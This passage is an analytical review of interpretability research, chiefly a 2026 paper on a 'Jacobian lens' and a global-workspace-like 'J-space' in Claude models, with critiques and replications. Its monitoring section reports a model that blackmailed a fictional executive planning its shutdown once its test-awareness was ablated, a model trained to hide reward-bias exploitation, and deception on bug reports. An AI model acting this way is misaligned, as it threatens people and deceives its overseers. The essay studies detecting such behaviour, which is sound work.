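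An explanation of a whole network doesn't have to repeat everything the network has stored. A telephone directory may have a million entries, but "find the name and read the number beside it" explains how to get any answer from it, even though the rule doesn't let us shorten the directory. Similarly, a researcher might explain how a language model retrieves facts and look up the facts in the weights. An explanation can also be as long as a textbook and still be shorter than the weights. But leaving out the stored facts works only if the network keeps them reasonably separate from its procedures. Language models use many narrow rules for arithmetic, which suggests that they may not always do this.

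The point about rare cases is harder to answer. In principle, an explanation with a known limit on how much it leaves unexplained would identify the inputs it doesn't cover, as Wu and colleagues' program does. Nobody yet has such a limit for a large model, so a short explanation of one could easily miss the cases that matter most.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control a model. They point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when whole layers are missing, and take this as a sign that the organisation matters more than the individual components. This is a good argument against explaining a network one component at a time, but a pattern still needs to be tested on new inputs. The sentiment direction, for example, did poorly on real film reviews.

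### Whether a theory of learning could help

A general theory of training might supply the principles that circuit research lacks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, is beginning to emerge. They hope it will be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, simple laws relating performance to model size, and similar representations in different models.

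Modular addition illustrates what such a theory could add. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses experiments and a mathematical analysis of two-layer networks to explain why training from a random start reliably produces the sines and cosines that earlier researchers had found. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, meaning that some features succeed because of a lucky starting point. If a theory shows that training under certain conditions must produce a mechanism, a researcher has a reason to expect that mechanism in networks nobody has analyzed, which on Hempel's account is what distinguishes a law from an accidental regularity.

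But Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict coarse statistics, and they prefer accurate predictions about average cases to guarantees about the worst case. They also say their theory shouldn't describe everything. A theory could predict a language model's average error very well without showing which heads copy names or how the model will respond to one unusual prompt, so it can't replace an account of the particular network.

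It might help most with the errors that make compact proofs fail. In the example with 100 parts, the worst-case error was 49.5 and the typical error was about 0.7, and the difference depended entirely on whether the interactions cancel. A theory that explained when such errors cancel in trained networks could justify an estimate closer to 0.7. Gross and colleagues suggest a similar move from worst-case guarantees to estimates for typical cases. Such an estimate would not be a proof about every input, but it would give researchers better grounds for expecting an explanation to hold on untested inputs.

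## Judging a recent case: the averaged Jacobian and the global workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic use an average of derivatives to argue that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can report, keep active on request and reason with, while most of its processing takes place elsewhere. They compare this set to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness that goes back to Bernard Baars. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and we become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues test whether models have something that functions like this workspace, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

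### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, changes the model's final-layer vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. Each of these effects has its own Jacobian. The Jacobian lens averages them over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

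This gives one matrix per layer, which is the same for every prompt. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by that matrix and then applies the model's own last steps, which are normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a score for every token. For example, on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the last steps directly, as if every layer used the last layer's coordinates.

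Each token has a lens vector at each layer, which is the token's row of the matrix $W_UJ_\ell$. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so adding and subtracting any number of lens vectors could probably produce any activation. The J-space is much smaller because it contains only sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space part is the closest such sum. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main test model, these parts never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations after subtracting what random vectors would explain.

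Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space works as a workspace from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the model's layers.

### What follows from the definition

Any transformer has a J-space, even one with random weights, so finding one is not a discovery. The definition guarantees only that adding a small vector $d$ to an activation changes a token's score by about $v\cdot d$ on average, where $v$ is the token's lens vector. The average is over the positions and prompts used to compute the matrix, and the approximation ignores the final normalisation.

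A slope of 0.5 in every context has the same mean as a slope of 50 in one context out of a hundred and zero in the others. Averaging therefore can't distinguish these two cases, although Gurnee and colleagues say it separates a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one context. Slopes can also cancel, as they do for the absolute-value network, so the lens may miss a direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half.

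The lens multiplies the whole activation by the mean slopes and leaves out the constant term that Hernandez and colleagues included in their decoders, so it is not a tangent approximation of the model's output. A high lens score therefore means that the activation points along a word's lens vector, not that the model is about to output the word.

Gurnee and colleagues compare several versions of the lens in an appendix and report that their qualitative results don't depend on which one they use. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, reports that versions that count only the effect on the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including later positions. Ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and even one does fairly well. Averaging could still be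 important with so few prompts, because a single prompt of 128 tokens already contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over.

Nothing in the definition implies that a model uses lens vectors for anything except saying words. Only experiments can show that.

### Swapping what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". They then exchanged the activation's coordinates along two lens vectors. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the coordinates are $c=V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the new activation is

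$$h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, with new words that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. The new word reached the top five in 88% of trials.

This result is close to what the definition predicts, although a swap is too large a change for the definition to guarantee it. The researchers also tested whether the J-space is special, or whether any representation of "rugby" would have the same effect. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space part, made from 16 lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's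 variance.

They then did a similar experiment on reasoning, using 90 prompts that, like the one about spiders, require an unstated intermediate step. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| What they swapped | New word reaches the top five | Answer changes to match the new intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | no effect | 6% |

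Some of the gap between 59% and 5% comes from the experiment's design. The experiment measures whether the model outputs a word, and lens vectors are by definition the directions that promote words. Removing them from a concept vector should therefore make it promote words less.

The researchers also rescaled both parts to the same length. In the original concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, so the test compares their effects per unit of length, not at their natural sizes. A second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. The model often named the concept when they planted its J-space part, but rarely when they planted the remainder, even at several times the strength.

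The last row of the table controls for indirect effects. The remainder might work by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space, so the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values at every position and layer. In the naming task, this control may show very little. At the last layer, $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so the lens vector for "Rugby" is the direction that the unembedding uses to score "Rugby". If the researchers held the coordinate along that direction fixed at the last layer too, the model could hardly have produced "Rugby", however the remainder acted.

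### Swapping what the model reasons with

The second column of results is better evidence because the researchers swap a word other than the one the model outputs. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" on the prompt about legs, the answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swapping lens vectors produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

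One rival explanation is that the lens vector for "spider" already contains some of "8", so the swap brings in some of "6" directly. If so, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should work at the same depth, but in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier. This difference also counts against a similar rival that the reviewer considers, in which "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness and the model adds "capital city" to it without working out the country.

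The control is also more convincing here because holding the intermediate's coordinates fixed doesn't directly fix the answer. It still reduces the remainder's success from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space. A possible weakness is that the researchers held fixed all the tokens (up to 25) in the intermediate's J-space part, and the set for "China" might include "Beijing". Even so, this seems to be the paper's best evidence that the model reasons with these vectors.

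A workspace should also make one representation available to many operations. To test this, the researchers used the same swap on different questions about the same subject. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 such operations, though, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

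Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector. The researchers measured this strength before making the swap, so it could become a proper limit on the claim's domain. They would need to choose a threshold first and then test it on new subjects. Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for the weak results on numbers. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions that don't match any single token.

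### Which tasks need the J-space

Many human skills run without conscious attention, so a representation that affected everything would not be much like a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for tasks that use a piece of information but don't need it in the J-space.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations over the accompanying question. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. The swap did not alter the passage itself, so the model could still see Spanish words to imitate. Continuing the text therefore doesn't depend on the swapped representation, but this may only be because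 the model has another source of the same information.

The experiment on line lengths, which uses a version of the character-counting task from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, avoids this problem. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text with line breaks, the lens showed no numbers, although the model broke the lines at about the right place. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the model had to give the first letter of the count, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap had no effect on line breaks.

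The failure to move the line breaks isn't separate evidence, because swapping two coordinates that are both near zero changes almost nothing. The useful finding is that the same information appears in the J-space for one question and not for another. This pattern appeared across 11 passages.

The researchers also removed much of the J-space at once. At each position, over a band of layers, they took out the ten most active lens vectors, except those for tokens the intact model was likely to say next. Most predictions of ordinary text changed little. The most extensive version of this ablation reduced accuracy on the prompts with an unstated step to nearly zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a given passage. Performance on translation, summaries, trivia questions and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance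 on school arithmetic problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, which fits the idea that writing replaces some of the work of the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space serves flexible reasoning rather than automatic processing. But most of the tasks the model still did well on after the J-space vectors were removed offer a short list of possible answers or an answer to copy from the text, while most of those it did worse on require it to produce its own words. Trivia questions don't obviously need more flexible reasoning than a multiple-choice exam. Removing vectors that promote words might just make it harder for the model to find the right word. The model still produced fluent prose in the tests on ordinary text, which is some evidence against this explanation. Asking the same trivia questions with and without a list of answers would distinguish the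 two explanations.

The researchers admit that they can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space. They also suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a model if the model can do it without the J-space. Then "automatic tasks don't need the J-space" would be true whatever the experiments showed. For the claim to be useful, researchers would have to sort tasks into flexible and automatic before running the ablation.

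### Where the workspace begins and ends

The claim about layers rests partly on a comparison of the lens vectors at different depths. The researchers used centred kernel alignment to measure how similarly the vectors are arranged relative to one another in each pair of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three blocks, which the researchers call sensory, workspace and motor, by analogy with the brain. Lens readings are mostly noise in the sensory block and match the model's next word in the motor block.

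Gurnee and colleagues call the boundary with the motor block "somewhat post-hoc". They add that some models change more gradually, and that the blocks look sharper than they are because the analysis used only 25 layers. The early layers may also look empty because of the averaging. They are far from the last layer, so their Jacobians cover more computation, and the average may lose information that the model uses there.

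Some evidence for the early boundary doesn't involve the lens. The researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's to the other's as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's. This is evidence that processing changes at that depth, but it doesn't show that a workspace starts there, because a network could settle on one reading of its input for many reasons.

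The researchers also examined how widely the model distributes J-space contents. In the workspace layers, the next MLP amplified lens vectors about ten times as much as random vectors. Some amplification is expected, since a lens vector is by definition a direction that affects later outputs. Their test of attention heads is more informative. They switched off the 1% of workspace heads that copy lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. The rate at which the model reported a planted thought fell from 0.54 to 0.09, whereas switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

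### Replications on other models

The reviewer divides the work into four claims:

- Models have a "cognitive space" that stores some intermediate results.
- Both lenses can find it, and the Jacobian lens is better.
- The Jacobian lens is useful in practice, for instance in safety audits.
- This space is analogous to a global workspace.

The reviewer is convinced of the first two and partly convinced of the third, and gives no strong opinion on the fourth. The division helps because a model could store its intermediate results in a shared format without having much else in common with a workspace in the brain.

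With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, the reviewer also built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reports replicating the core claims. The details are more mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Keeping a concept active on request | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
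| Blocks of layers | Less clean, with four or five overlapping bands |
| Facts with an unstated step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The result on facts matters most. In Sonnet 4.5, the difference between swapping intermediates and swapping answers was the main reason to reject the idea that "France" works by bringing in "Paris", but in Qwen that idea is still possible. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy, and that experimental error or a weaker model could explain the other failures. Both suggestions are reasonable, but for now the replication is much stronger evidence that the lens can find meaningful concepts in another model than that the model reasons with them. The reviewer also says they needed less persuasion than others might, because they already suspected such a space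 existed.

The Jacobian lens did worse in an amateur researcher's comparison on GPT-2. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's own next token in all 11 layers tested in the small version and in 22 of 23 in the medium one. This isn't a serious problem for the workspace claim, because a lens that shows "spider" before the model outputs "8" should do badly at predicting "8". In Sonnet 4.5, too, the Jacobian lens mostly fails to predict the next token until the last few layers. The logit lens is also known to work fairly well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because its average includes effects on later positions. The comparison didn't test any unstated intermediates, so it shows only that the Jacobian lens isn't better at everything in every model. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace depends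 on a model's size.

### Whether the workspace claim could fail

Hoel, a consciousness researcher, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026) that the approach is circular, because a theory of consciousness can't be tested if its predictions come from the same source as the evidence. The usual evidence that people are conscious of something is that they can report it. The J-space consists of whatever the model is disposed to report, so a theory that identifies consciousness with the J-space's contents could never conflict with the model's reports. He adds that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model might say, captures much of the same structure. He also questions the other properties of a workspace, asking how a model could report information without also reasoning with it.

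The first part of this is a fair objection to using the J-space as a measure of consciousness, but a weaker one to the claim about how the model is organised. A network could keep one copy of a value for answering questions about it and another for computing with it. Swapping the first copy would then change the network's reports but not its reasoning. The character count seems to be a real example, since the model uses it to break lines while the lens shows no number. The experiment in which swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs could therefore have turned out differently, which makes its result a discovery. The failures in Qwen also show that the tests can fail.

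Hoel has a stronger case about the layers. In the last few layers, the lens reads out words that the model is about to say. These are clearly reportable, and Gurnee and colleagues give no criterion for excluding them from the workspace. Hoel also shows an early analysis, by someone at the company Prime Intellect, in which open models don't have three sharp blocks. He doesn't want to rely on it heavily, and it isn't an exact replication, but it agrees with the less clean bands in Qwen. So for this structure, which is clear in Sonnet 4.5, the title's claim about "language models" goes beyond the evidence.

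Predicting something new is a good way to answer a charge of circularity. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) propose several experiments that psychologists use to test conscious processing in people. They helped develop the neuronal version of the workspace theory and discussed drafts with Anthropic's team, so they aren't entirely independent. But their suggestions led to tests that the original work had not included.

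In one test, the model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The model was then told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when told to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when told to avoid it. Removing the vector from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. In people, avoiding an obvious response is a standard sign of conscious control. In another test, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that ablating the J-space harms the model's prediction of the last word only when other words come between the two.

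Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, but they also list differences from the brain. A transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers, whereas the brain's workspace relies on them. The J-space can contain about 25 active lens vectors, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of the 25 may be aspects of one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at a time. Dehaene and Naccache also say that "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, has yet to be fully demonstrated. The experiment with mixtures of countries, added later, partly addresses this concern.

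The Anthropic team also made a prediction of its own. If a model reasons with representations of what it could say, training it to say different things when someone interrupts it should also change how it behaves without interruptions. The team trained Haiku 4.5 only on its replies to interruptions that asked it to reflect on its principles. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement. The reviewer likes the experiment but thinks that other theories of language models could also have suggested it. The results of removing the vectors are more specific evidence, because they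 connect the change in behaviour to the lens vectors.

### Using the lens to monitor a model

The J-space could be useful in practice if it reveals reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one test, Opus 4.5 received invented search results and ignored them in its answer. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in its reward system and hide this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in that model even on unrelated questions, but never in an ordinary version of it. The logit lens showed neither word.

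In another experiment, set in a fictional company, Sonnet 4.5 finds compromising information about an executive who plans to shut the model down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model now stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it represented the situation as a test. But the reviewer points out that the ablation may mainly stop the model from writing those words. A model that has written that it is being tested will probably act as if it is, so keeping it from writing this could change its behaviour without changing much else. The reviewer still expects some of the effect to be real.

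These examples show that the lens can suggest hypotheses an auditor might not have considered, but not how often it would miss a hidden plan or raise a false alarm. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readings, and they haven't measured how common these are. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. It also lists concepts without their relations, so a reader who sees "threat" beside "user" can't tell who is threatening whom. A thoroughly practised harmful behaviour might not pass through the J-space. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to make a model safe.

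The table below separates the claims, from those closest to the definition to those furthest from it.

| Claim | Domain tested | Main evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small step along a lens vector makes its token more likely on average | Text resembling the training data | Follows from the definition, apart from the final normalisation | Measure how much the slopes vary between contexts |
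| Reports depend on the J-space part of a concept | Single-token concepts in 14 categories, mainly in Sonnet 4.5 | 59% success for the J-space part, 5% for the remainder | Have the model report by choosing a letter, so that it doesn't say the swapped word |
| The model reasons with J-space contents | Facts with one unstated step, in three Claude models | 61% against 28%, falling to 6% with the coordinates held fixed | Repeat the comparison of intermediates and answers on harder facts in open models |
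| One representation serves many operations | 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers | 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 at double strength | Predict from the strength of the original concept which new swaps will work |
| Flexible tasks need the J-space and automatic ones don't | Passages in which the language or line length matters, and 14 tasks | Swaps change reports but not continuations, and ablation harms some tasks much more than others | Classify tasks in advance, and ask the same questions with and without a list of answers |
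| The workspace occupies a middle band of layers | Clearest in Sonnet 4.5 | Similarity between layers, and abrupt switching with mixed inputs | Fix the criteria for both boundaries, then apply them to every layer of many models |
| Language models in general have a global workspace | Claude models, with a partial replication in Qwen 3.6 27B | Several functional similarities to the brain's workspace | Run the full set of experiments on models of different sizes and families |
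| The lens reveals hidden reasoning | Selected audits and models with deliberately trained faults | Relevant words that are missing from the output | Measure missed cases and false alarms on transcripts that nobody selected for their readings |
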